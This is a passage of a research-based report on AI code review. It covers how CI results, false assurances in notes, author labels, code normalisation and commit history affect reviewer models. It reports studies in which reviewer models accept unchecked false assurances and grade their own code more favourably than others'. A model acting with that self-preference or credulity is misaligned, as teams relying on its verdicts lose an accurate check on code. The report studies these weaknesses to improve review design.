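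The comparison has a weakness, though. In the false-assurance condition, the invented guarantee replaced a true warning, so some of the lost recall may come from the missing warning rather than the lie. Consistent with this, when Liu and Gao deleted all assurances from the notes, true and false, recall did not recover in the false-assurance condition, and it fell by 10 points where the notes were true. This casts doubt on withholding alone as a solution. Unlike a green mark, however, the deleted assurances named an operation and the condition that protected it, which can direct a model to the right place.

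Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes. Rewording each assurance as a claim for the model to verify raised recall under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose the method. On new functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. It worked better to check the claims in a separate call and list those that the code contradicts. In a test on 300 new pairs, planned in advance, this raised the DeepSeek chat model's recall under false assurances from 54% to 66% and did no harm when the notes were true. Qwen-Plus's recall rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances and fell five points when the notes were true, but both changes could be chance. The separate check doubles the number of calls.

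It is unclear how much of this applies to a green mark. The mark is usually accurate about the tests, which did run and pass. The error is to conclude that the code is sound, and no single line of code refutes that conclusion. The nearest equivalent to Liu and Gao's remedy would be a separate call to check whether any test covers the behaviour that the change affects. For Mara's free-shipping change the answer would be no, because no test checks the invoice, and the reviewer would learn far more from that answer than from the mark.

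### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a study of how often experienced maintainers would accept code that passes a benchmark's tests. Four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified issues, most of which had passed the automated grader. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR scored models relative to that baseline. For example, a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time scores 50%.

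By this measure, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, or 35 points lower without the baseline adjustment. Maintainers rejected patches mainly for not fixing the issue, breaking other code, or being of poor quality. Poor quality included wordiness and ignoring the project's conventions, which no ordinary test would detect and many teams would not call defects. The gap therefore overstates how many faulty patches the tests let through. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

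METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. The maintainers could not see test runs or style-checker output themselves, because METR had placed the patches in old copies of the projects, where CI no longer worked. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch, although they may have recognised some of the human ones. The maintainers rejected a large share of the patches despite knowing that they had passed, which counts against the idea that a pass must make a reviewer less careful. But METR had no comparison group of maintainers who were not told about the pass, so the study cannot show whether the information made them more lenient.

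A failed test was much stronger evidence in this setting than a passed one. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the grader, and found that the grader had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. Those patches were not a random sample, and people had already screened the benchmark's tests for fairness, which rarely happens in ordinary projects.

CI failures also do not account for most rejections. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests that coding agents had submitted to open-source projects. Only 35.7% showed a technical failure, such as a failed check or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicate or abandoned work, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

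### What a failure is good for

The first argument against withholding build results is that reviewing a change that does not compile wastes money and, worse, the time of the developer who reads the review. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a model that screens AI-written patches before engineers see them, because poor patches waste engineers' time and may erode their trust in the system. On a benchmark, the model rejected 72 unacceptable patches and 11 acceptable ones. A team can avoid wasting effort on failed builds without showing the reviewer any results by starting the review only after CI passes. This delays the review, and a model that knows the rule can infer that CI passed.

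A stronger objection is that "CI status" covers two very different things. One is a verdict, pass or fail. The other is the output of the run, which may include the name of the failed test, the expected and actual values, and the line where the program stopped. The verdict by itself is thin. As *Large Language Model Critics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Code Changes* (2025) points out, a build status tells you nothing about whether the program does what it should. (Logs have their own drawback, since they can take a lot of interpretation.)

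The line Mara edited in her first commit is correct, but the commit failed an outdated test. A reviewer that sees only that the test failed has reason to suspect the edited line. If it also sees that the test expected a shipping charge at exactly 50 euros and found none, it can compare this with the purpose of the change and conclude that the test is out of date. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes models that make a similar judgment. They receive a test, its failure message and execution trace, the diff and a guess at the diff's purpose, and they decide whether the failure is an unexpected result of the change, which they could not do without the test output.

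Passing results can also help a reviewer rule out possible defects. For example, if the build succeeded and the tests ran the file, the reviewer can rule out a missing import. This avoids a false alarm without lowering recall.

It is less clear how much test output improves verdicts. Farrag had six current models review 1,036 short programs, with and without the results of running the examples in each program's written requirement. The results showed the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched. With them, the models rejected 1.5 percentage points fewer of the correct programs and accepted 0.5 points fewer of the buggy ones. Both kinds of error fell, so the models' judgment did improve, but only slightly. Farrag later found that many of the supposedly correct programs were defective. With corrected labels, the fall in false rejections was 0.4 points and could be chance.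 Farrag also had to repeat the reviews of 389 programs because the results given to the models had been wrong or incomplete, so a team that feeds logs to a reviewer should check that they arrive correct and complete.

Guo and colleagues report a far larger effect. They distinguish between an agent's own account of its work, evidence that nobody has checked, and the results of checks that the review system has run itself. "All tests pass" in a pull request's description is the first kind, and a CI run is closer to the third. When six reviewer models received the official test results in place of unchecked evidence, five caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches, and two judged all 122 cases correctly. But the official tests also defined the right answers, so a reviewer only had to repeat what it had read, and Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit. They also tried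 an approach that a team could use without official tests, having a model write tests and keeping only those that failed before the patch. That system caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the acceptable patches, mostly in cases that its automatic checks had left undecided.

### Running a test and reading a result

A reviewer that runs its own tests can choose what to check. For Mara's change, it could place an order for exactly 50 euros and compare the checkout page with the invoice, a comparison that no CI log contains. This probably helps explain why OpenAI's reviewer improved once it could run code.

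A model that is allowed to run code may not run the right thing. Shen and colleagues' reviewers could run code, yet even in the best case they accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. In a side experiment, Farrag let OpenAI's coding agent Codex run Python while it reviewed programs. When Codex ran anything, it usually ran its own rewritten version, which tests the proposed fix but does not confirm the alleged fault in the original. Hiding the CI status is also less effective when a reviewer can run the project's test suite, because it can find out for itself whether the suite passes. It is an open question whether a pass reduces the model's scrutiny less when the model runs the tests itself than when it reads the result in the prompt.

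A team that already has the result of a check can show it to the model or apply it to the model's verdict afterwards. *ProofPatch* (2026) compares the two on a different task, deciding whether a mathematical statement written in Lean (a language in which a computer checks proofs) means the same as its version in ordinary words. Adding the checker's evidence to the prompt barely changed the model's accuracy, which was 0.840 with the evidence and 0.845 without it. Using the strictest part of that evidence to veto the model's verdicts raised accuracy to 0.847. The veto changed seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts, five of them for the better. This only slightly favours applying the result afterwards, because the model had already flagged most of what the checker found.

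A team can also have the reviewer judge the code alone, record that verdict, and then show the reviewer the test output, after which the reviewer may revise it. The first verdict is safe to combine with the CI status, and the reviewer can still use a log that points to the faulty line when revising. Liu and Gao tried this order with their notes, and it was the only arrangement in which true notes measurably helped, raising accuracy by five percentage points. They saw that gain on the functions they used for development and did not repeat the test on new ones.

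## Author identity

Most of the evidence on hiding an author's name comes from studies of people. These studies show that a job title can change how a reviewer rates identical code, and that removing the name often fails to hide the author. Language models, by contrast, are poor at recognising authors when simply asked to, but they rate some coding styles higher than others, which can favour one author over another even without a name.

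### How labels change human ratings

*Where AI Use Is Normalized*, by Jenna Butler and colleagues, provides the cleanest recent measurement of how author labels affect code review ratings. In autumn 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece had an invented author with a gender-neutral picture and the title of either Level 1 Engineer (a junior grade) or Principal Engineer. The commit message stated either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that no AI was involved. The researchers assigned the titles and AI statements at random, so any consistent difference in ratings between labels must come from the labels themselves.

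The engineers rated code from "junior" authors as lower in quality, less readable and less secure. A senior title raised the combined rating of the code by 0.15 standard deviations and the combined rating of the author's competence by 0.18, enough to move an average author from the 50th to about the 57th percentile. Senior and junior reviewers showed about the same bias. The title did not affect how many comments the engineers left, and Butler and colleagues did not ask whether they would approve the change. The study therefore shows that a title affects reviewers' opinions of code, but it does not show that a title affects which defects they report.

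The AI statement had no detectable effect on any rating, unlike in earlier studies. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI, and Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) add in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to Butler and colleagues, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code, so familiarity with AI may explain the difference. Another possible reason is that the Microsoft label described a person using a tool, whereas the label in an older experiment by Huang and colleagues described a machine working alone. Engineers in that experiment rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than patches labelled as human.

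Some participants may have missed the labels. The AI statement was one sentence in a commit message, and nobody checked whether participants had read it. Some had, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. When asked for the author's grade, participants gave the assigned one only 48.1% of the time. Butler and colleagues think that many of them answered with the grade the code seemed to deserve. If many had overlooked the title instead, its effect on those who read it would be larger than its average effect.

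People are also bad at reporting their own bias. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture but only 2% reported doing so. Reviewers who say that an author's name makes no difference to them may therefore be mistaken.

### Google's trial of anonymous authors

In early 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues tested the effects of hiding authors' names in everyday code review at Google (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). Their browser extension removed the author's name from Google's review tool and its emails. Three hundred engineers used it for 5,217 reviews, while a control group of 95 reviewed as usual. After approving a change, reviewers in the anonymous group said whether they knew who had written it and, if so, gave a name.

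| Reviewer's guess | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Uncertain, no guess | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Wrong | 2.1% | 0.4% |

The two kinds of review differ in how well the author and reviewer know each other. Most ordinary reviews at Google take place within a team. A readability review checks whether a change follows the best practices of its programming language, and Google randomly assigns it to a reviewer from a pool that can include hundreds of people.

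In 53% of cases, reviewers recognised the author from context, such as the part of the codebase or the nature of the change. In another 24%, the author and reviewer had been in contact, often because the author had asked for the review. Gaps in the extension's coverage, such as a linked design document that named the author, accounted for only 11%, so better software would not have helped much.

Anonymity did not measurably slow the reviews. Typical reviewing time rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes in the anonymous group and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes in the control group. After Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups and their changes, the gap could be due to chance. Afterwards, 59% of the reviewers said anonymity had made no difference to their speed, while 36% thought it had slowed them down. To measure quality, the researchers counted how often Google later reversed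 a merged change. Changes reviewed anonymously were no more likely to be reversed than those the same people had reviewed just before or after the trial.

These results are weaker evidence for anonymity than they look. Reviewers knew the author in three quarters of ordinary reviews, so the trial mostly shows that hiding the author's name does no harm, and it cannot show what happens when reviewers don't know who the author is. Comparing the reviews where they guessed correctly with the others would not isolate the effect of not knowing, because Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that the two sets differed in other ways. They also did not measure whether anonymity reduced bias, which would have taken a larger study.

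Of the reviewers' 233 answers about the main drawback, 48% mentioned missing context, such as why the change was needed, how urgent it was or how well its author knew the code. Another 21% said that it was harder to settle a question by talking to the author. Of 198 answers about the main benefit, 33% described more thorough reviews. One engineer said that not knowing whether the author was an expert "made me pay more attention to the content".

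Reviewers used the extension's button to reveal the author in only 47 of about 5,160 reviews, but 52% considered such a button essential. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend including the button, showing the author's time zone, and revealing the name after approval. By 2022, Google's own review tool could replace authors' names with anonymous animals (Murphy-Hill, 2022, *Using research to make code review more equitable*).

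Withholding the author's name takes less information from a reviewer model than from a human reviewer. The name can remind a person of an earlier conversation about why the change was needed, but the model has had no such conversation. The author can give the reason in the pull request's description, which the model receives with or without a name. The model may also be less likely to guess who wrote the change, because a model that sees only the diff and the description has no record of who promised the fix in a team meeting.

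### Recognising the author from the code

Even when the author's name is withheld, a programmer's habits can reveal who wrote the code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reports that language models without special training matched code to one of many human programmers with accuracies of up to 65% for C++ and 68.7% for Java, given a single earlier sample from each programmer. A reviewer model that can run `git blame` has plenty of such samples, each labelled with a name. But the models in that experiment were asked to identify the author, which a reviewer looking for bugs has little reason to do.

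Code written by language models also has a recognisable style. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) presents a collection of 32,000 C programs by eight models for training classifiers, small programs that learn to tell the models apart. In *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026), a classifier of this kind picked the right model out of five 95% of the time, and about 88% of the time when the comments were removed.

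Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether general-purpose models could recognize their own code when simply asked. They had five models (Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solve short Python exercises, then showed each model one solution at a time and asked whether the solution was its own. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-5 never answered yes in 1,668 attempts, while Grok and Gemini answered yes for 58% to 97% of the solutions, depending on the exercises and on whose code it was.

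When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their accuracy varied widely depending on which model wrote the other solution. Claude Haiku was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek but only 32% against GPT-5, mostly because of length. Claude's solution was the longer one in 89% of its pairs with DeepSeek and 33% of its pairs with GPT-5. Across 14 pairings of models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own solution was longer. Most of the models seem to have assumed that the longer, better documented solution was theirs.

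Some models could tell two styles apart but attributed them to the wrong models. Barkhordar and Thapa asked GPT-5.3-Codex which of two solutions came from Claude Opus 4.6 and which from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and it identified Claude's in 7.8% of cases. Opus had almost never written docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function), whereas nearly all of Claude Haiku's solutions had one. GPT-5.3-Codex may have applied to one Claude model what was true of another, or it may have credited the more polished solution to the model it considered better. Either way, a reviewer that guesses the author from style may act on a wrong guess.

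In an early version of the same experiment, the prompt listed the two authors' names in the same order as their solutions, so judges could match them by position. Judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs, far above what most of them achieved after Barkhordar and Thapa randomized the order of the names.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, are less sceptical that models can recognise their own text. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. They too found that models tend to claim whichever text they consider better, and that results depend heavily on how the question is asked. But they estimated how well each model would do against a rival of equal general quality, where that tendency should not help. When models chose between two texts in a single prompt, the estimate was above chance for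 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above it for 17. Models therefore probably have some ability to recognise their own text, though it is weak and unreliable.

### A preference without a name

A reviewer can favour its own code without recognising it. Barkhordar and Thapa also showed models two solutions without naming the authors and asked which was better, telling them to judge correctness first and ignore comments and formatting. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of 254 pairs. Claude's solutions may have been better, so this figure alone doesn't prove bias. Gemini, judging the same pairs as a neutral party, chose Claude's solution in 63.4%. The difference of 11.8 percentage points is Claude's self-preference.

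Much of Claude's preference for its own code came from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, despite being told to ignore docstrings. It also preferred the documented solution 76% of the time when it compared Gemini's code with DeepSeek's and neither solution was its own. Claude showed no preference for its own code over Gemini's, which was equally well documented.

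Barkhordar and Thapa then normalised the code by rewriting it in a uniform style without changing what it does. On the 184 normalised pairs that remained, Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9%, so the difference between them fell from 11.8 points to −1.1. This fits the documentation explanation well, although normalisation removed several other cues at the same time. The experiment is also limited because Claude was the only model with a clear preference for its own code, the size of that preference depends on Gemini's own preferences as the neutral judge, and the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines.

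The cause of a grader's bias hardly matters to a team that compares coding agents. A grader that gives higher scores to code with docstrings will favour whichever agent writes them, even if the agents' names are hidden.

A team also cannot assume that a stronger model will be fairer. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 20 models using pairs of general text answers of about equal quality. More capable models were no less biased, and some were more biased. Asking the models to compare the answers on each aspect of quality separately, instead of making one overall choice, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

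Recognising its own text can also directly cause a model to prefer it, at least after training. St. Amand and colleagues trained three small models to identify their own text, and two of them then ranked it higher when judging. When the researchers trained those two to identify a different model's text as their own, both ranked that model's text higher. So although documentation explains most of what Barkhordar and Thapa saw, a model that became better at recognising its own text might develop a bias that persists after a change of style.

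Whether a reviewer improves code depends more on its ability than on any such bias. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in Codex) solve 116 programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's, without being told which model had written them, and kept or corrected each one.

| Author of the draft | Correct before review | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
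|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The counts behind these percentages are weak evidence of self-preference. Claude broke 3 of its own 106 correct programs and 5 of GPT-5.5's 83, while GPT-5.5 broke 6 of its own 83 and 13 of Claude's 106. Each model was about half as likely to break its own correct programs as the other model's, perhaps because familiar code looks right. But the counts are small enough that the difference could be chance, and the two models' programs solved partly different problems.

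A team can use such differences by having its software choose the reviewer according to the author, without telling the reviewer who the author is. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that one review by the model that wrote the work and one by a different model caught 56.7% of 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the author model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews, so the support for mixing reviewers is tentative.

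### What a quarter of a million pull requests can show

If AI reviewers favour their own products' work, the bias could affect many reviews. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 public pull requests that an AI product had written and at least one AI product had reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them. A different product reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that also had a same-product review. Same-product reviews grew from 40 pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 in the third.

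The data do not suggest that products review their own work more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q, two other coding agents, showed similar gaps, while Codex showed almost no gap. Most of the difference came from a few pull requests with very many comments. CodeRabbit, which only reviews code, showed a pattern that looks more like bias. It suggested restructuring the code in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and in 10.5% of those on Copilot's.

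Neither pattern shows that the author's identity influenced the reviewer. The products work on different projects, in different languages, and on changes of different sizes. Claude Code's changes may have needed more restructuring. Nobody knows which pull requests were defective, so a reviewer that comments more could be more thorough or just making more unnecessary comments. Two products may also run on the same model, and one product may use several, so the product doesn't identify the model.

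Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified AI-written pull requests by signatures such as a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line or a company's account name. The reviewers may have been able to see these signatures too, so the data cannot show whether they reacted to the label or to the code. Observational data like this can show how common each pairing is and which differences are worth testing. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest an experiment in which known models write equivalent pull requests and reviewers see them with the source hidden and the formatting or names changed.

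### Normalising code and what it costs

Normalisation is easiest to understand from an example. Suppose the shop's original shipping rule, before Mara's fix, looked like this:

```python
def shipping_cost(total):
    """Orders of 50 euros or more ship free."""
    standard_rate = 4.90
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return standard_rate
```

The method that Barkhordar and Thapa used removes comments, docstrings and type annotations (notes on what kind of value a variable holds). It replaces the names of local variables with `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the result in a standard layout:

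```python
def shipping_cost(v0):
    v1 = 4.9
    if v0 > 50:
        return 0
    return v1
```

Both versions do the same thing. But in the original, shipping is free at 50 euros according to the docstring, while the code charges for it, so a careful reader can find the bug without knowing anything else about the shop. The normalised version doesn't contain this contradiction. Barkhordar and Thapa confirmed that normalised programs passed the same tests as before, but they did not test whether a reviewer could still find the defects.

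A reviewer who must judge readability loses even more, because readability depends mostly on names, comments and layout. Remarks about readability are a large part of real reviews. Of CodeRabbit's comments on pull requests by Codex, 29% suggested restructuring and another 20% were about minor style points. On normalised code, a reviewer would either have nothing to say about names and comments or complain about `v0`, a name the author never wrote.

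The rewriting can also introduce faults. An early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's program left some names unchanged, and a later one broke import statements inside functions. A good reviewer would report a broken import as the author's mistake. Normalisation also shortened the solutions by 16% to 58%, so a team would have to map each comment back to the original line.

Normalising the code does not make it anonymous. A trained classifier could still tell GPT-5's normalised solutions from another model's in 93% to 96% of pairs. For model pairings without GPT-5, the figure was 58% to 83%. Some differences in length also remain, and Claude Haiku still labelled GPT-5's longer solutions as its own.

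In live review, these drawbacks seem to outweigh the modest gain in fairness. Comparing the work of several coding agents is different, because a grader's bias towards one agent's style can change the ranking. For these comparisons, a team could judge correctness on normalised code and readability in a separate call on the original. It should also check some correctness verdicts against the original code, in case normalisation has hidden a contradiction like the one above.

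### The case for showing the name

Accountability is the most common argument for keeping the author visible. Someone has to understand a change, answer for it and repair it if it fails. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that when an AI wrote the code, they placed greater value on clear statements of ownership and records of where the code came from, and were more likely to withhold approval if doubts remained. The survey did not observe actual reviews. The concern is reasonable, but a team can address it by keeping the author's name in the project's records and showing it to the person who approves the merge, while withholding it from the reviewer model.

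A reviewer also needs to be able to ask the author questions, which a model can do without knowing the author's name. Mara, for example, can probably say whether her shop intends the invoice to follow the same rule as the checkout. The model can post that question on the pull request, and the hosting platform will notify Mara without revealing her name to the model. Some reviewers in Google's trial also wanted to adapt their explanations to the author's experience. A second model call could rewrite the comments for a beginner once the verdict is fixed.

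The strongest argument for showing the author's identity to an automated reviewer concerns unknown contributors. A stranger's pull request to a public project may be careless or malicious, and a long record of sound work is evidence about a contributor's next change. People may already give unfamiliar sources more attention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, although the AI-generated code may have needed the extra rounds.

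Telling a reviewer model that the author is a stranger is a poor way to get that extra attention, because in Shahriar and colleagues' experiments such labels mostly changed how readily models flagged code of any kind. A reassuring label would also help an attacker who had taken over a trusted developer's account. The team's software can make better use of the author's record by using it to decide how much review a change gets. For an unknown contributor, it could require a second human reader or run the model at a higher effort setting, which led Shen and colleagues' reviewers to accept fewer wrong patches. A good record should not reduce review below the normal level, because an attacker could then still benefit from a stolen account.

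In a few changes, the code itself includes the author's name. One reviewer in Google's trial had to reveal the author of a change that added the author's own name to the list of people who control a piece of code. The extension displayed that name as "redacted", so the reviewer could not check whether the author was giving themselves permission. A consistent placeholder would solve most of this problem. If the review packet shows `PERSON_1` both as the author and as the new entry on the list, the reviewer model can match the two without being given the name. It still could not determine whether that person should have the permission, so a human who knows the name should approve such changes.

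## Commit history and past reviews in live review

`git blame` shows who last changed a line of code, but it also leads to the commit that explains why the line exists. A team that deletes the history from the reviewer's working copy to hide the authors therefore deletes the explanations too. People use "history" to mean the repository's earlier code, the steps inside one pull request, comments from past reviews, or the dates and times of commits, and how much the reviewer loses depends on which of these the team removes.

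### Four kinds of history

| Kind | What a reviewer could learn about correctness | What could merely sway it |
|---|---|---|
| The repository's earlier code | Why a line exists and which files people changed together | A file's reputation for bugs, confident commit messages, authors' names |
| Steps inside one pull request | Which problems earlier reviews found and how the author tried to fix them | "Resolved" marks, an earlier approval, a failed first attempt |
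| Past review comments | The team's conventions and its recurring mistakes | Old complaints that do not apply to this change |
| Dates and timing | Whether the change predates a relevant change to the main code | A commit at 3 a.m. or on a Friday |

In Mara's case, the commit history could expose the bug. Suppose the shop once raised its free-shipping threshold from 40 to 50 euros, and a single commit changed both the checkout file and the invoice file. A reviewer that looks up the history of Mara's line finds that commit and can flag that only one of the two files has changed this time. Searching the current code for `total > 50` might also find the invoice code, but not if that code uses a different name for the total.

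*AgentSZZ* (2026) describes an agent that traces bugs back to the commits that introduced them. It can find the commit that last changed a line, read that commit's message and diff, follow a function through its earlier versions, and search past commits for a piece of text. The agent has a fixed set of such operations instead of open access to Git. A team could give its reviewer a similar set that leaves names and dates out of the results.

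*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2027) hid the repository's history from three AI reviewers. The share of harmful changes they detected fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, counting only reviews that correctly identified the harm.

Old commit messages can mislead as well. "Validated all inputs, fully tested" is the kind of assurance that the models in Liu and Gao's study tended to repeat unchecked, though a reviewer can at least compare the message with the code. (In a benchmark, the history may also include later commits that reveal the answer. In a live review, nobody has written those yet.)

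### Atlassian's experiment with past changes and comments

In March 2026, Atlassian tested whether its reviewer did better with examples from the same team's past work. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* explains that the software takes the Jira issue linked to a pull request, looks for a similar earlier issue in the same repository, and shows the model the code changes and review comments from that earlier issue. The main trial used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran for a week on customers' pull requests.

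| Group | Reviews | Comments per review | Comments that developers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past examples | 7,777 | 2.28 | 31.92% |
| Past changes and comments | 875 | 2.11 | 41.90% |

With past changes but no comments, the share was 36.86%. The model also wrote slightly fewer comments when it had both past changes and comments, but that does not explain the improvement. If "useful" means that the developer changed the code in response, multiplying the columns gives about 0.73 useful comments per review without examples and 0.88 with them.

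The groups are very unequal in size, which is a reason for caution. The trial covered 15,616 reviews, and 7,839 of them, almost half, were outside the control group. This suggests that Atlassian split the reviews evenly and that the 875 are the reviews in the test half for which the software found both kinds of example. If so, they all come from pull requests with a properly linked issue and a similar earlier pull request, whereas the control group contains pull requests of every sort. Comments on such familiar work may be easier to act on even without examples. A fairer control group would contain only pull requests for which the software found examples but withheld them.

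The share of comments that developers act on also doesn't measure accuracy. In one of Atlassian's cases, the model used a past change to determine where `const` belonged in a function's signature, which it could not have inferred from the current code. Two more comments based on the same change were about spacing. The developer acted on all three comments, so they count equally toward the share.

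Atlassian did measure precision and recall in an earlier offline test, by comparing the model's comments with those of human reviewers. On 220 issues, giving the model both past changes and past comments as examples raised precision from 5.9% to 8.3% and recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, but both gains could be due to chance. Only one of the test's twelve comparisons was statistically significant, which would not be surprising even if the examples had no effect.

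Some of the benefit may come from showing the model what a good comment looks like. In *When More Retrieval Hurts*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1, a small open model, past human reviews as examples. They scored its output by how closely the wording matched a human reviewer's comment on the same code.

| Past reviews in the prompt | Score, nine programming languages | Score, Java only |
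|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | 5.12 |
| One, chosen at random | 11.29 | 10.88 |
| One, the best match | 12.32 | 12.96 |
| Three best matches | 11.76 | 11.74 |
| Five best matches | 10.81 | 10.80 |

A random review has no particular connection to the code, yet it produced 84% of the best match's gain in the first collection and 73% in the second, so most of the gain probably came from style. Similar wording is a poor measure of whether a review is right, and a current model with detailed instructions may need less help with style. Still, Atlassian had no group that received random past examples, so its trial cannot separate the effect of knowing the project from the effect of practice in writing comments that developers like.

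### More context, worse reviews

Extra material can also make reviews worse. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests with their human reviewers' comments and tested eight models on a sample of 100. Each model saw the pull requests in three versions. The sizes below are in tokens (words or parts of words), and the scores are averages over the eight models.

| Review packet | Size | Average score |
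|---|---|---|
| Diff and a short summary | 2,000 tokens | 0.147 |
| The same, plus surrounding code | 2,200 tokens | 0.110 |
| The same, plus outlines of the tests | 2,500 tokens | 0.105 |

All eight models scored lower with the largest packet than with the smallest, although the two Mistral models recovered slightly when Kumar added the test outlines. The score combines recall and precision with penalties for invented problems and repetition, so a lower score does not by itself mean that the models found fewer faults. With only the diff and summary, the models found between 21% and 31% of the issues human reviewers had raised.

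The amount of context probably doesn't explain the fall, since most of it came with the first 200 extra tokens. Atlassian's reviewer read an average of 703,000 tokens per review without past examples and 871,000 with them, and developers acted on more of its comments when it had the examples.

The kind of material Kumar added, or the way he presented it, is a more likely cause. Scores fell most on issues that a reviewer can understand only from the surrounding code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 0.22 to 0.10 on these, even though Kumar had added surrounding code. Kumar argues that the models could no longer focus on the changed lines once unchanged code appeared beside them, but the experiment did not test this directly. The new material may also have displaced some of the diff, because Kumar's design sets aside 400 to 800 tokens for code from the changed files, yet the packet grew by only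 200.

SWE-PRBench is a reason not to add material merely because it is available, but it is not evidence against history itself, since none of the three packets contained past commits or past reviews. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), another code review benchmark, irrelevant material retrieved by the software was a significant cause of wrong comments. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the model did worse with five past reviews than with one, perhaps because the extra reviews gave it conflicting guidance.

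Atlassian reached a similar conclusion about examples from other repositories, which had different file names and frameworks. In two cases it examined, these examples either made no difference or made the review worse, so Atlassian limited the search to the same repository. Its measurements only weakly support that choice, because precision rose from 5.6% to 8.0% with the wider search, about as much as with the narrower one.

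### Earlier findings on the same pull request

A reviewer that returns to a pull request after a fix needs its earlier findings, or it may repeat them in different words. Cloudflare's system therefore supplies the full text of the previous review. But the reviewer may also see which findings somebody has marked as resolved, and treat those marks as proof that the problems were fixed.

Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, shows how a review comment can look settled while the problem it raised remains. A reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3, although quantities must be positive. The author first reformats the code, which makes the platform mark the comment as outdated even though the function behaves as before. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third version moves the check into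 a separate helper function and correctly rejects both, but a later edit to the helper makes it accept zero again. By then the comment has long looked settled, and the edit that reintroduced the problem did not touch the lines the comment was attached to.

Alenezi built artificial revision histories with 441 such concerns and tried several ways of tracking them. A rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. A rule that stopped checking after the first successful repair missed every problem that came back. Alenezi's own method attaches tests to each concern and reruns them whenever the code they depend on changes. It caught 80% of the recurrences and wrongly declared a problem resolved in 11% of cases. The programs were small and written for the study, so these figures do not show how often false resolutions happen in real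 projects, but they can happen under ordinary conditions.

Earlier reviewers' findings seem less dangerous than their marks, at least for people. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review code, and showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug. A comment about a type of bug that reviewers usually neglect made them more likely to find another of that type and no less likely to find a different one, although the researchers had expected it to narrow their attention. A comment about a type that reviewers normally look for made no detectable difference.

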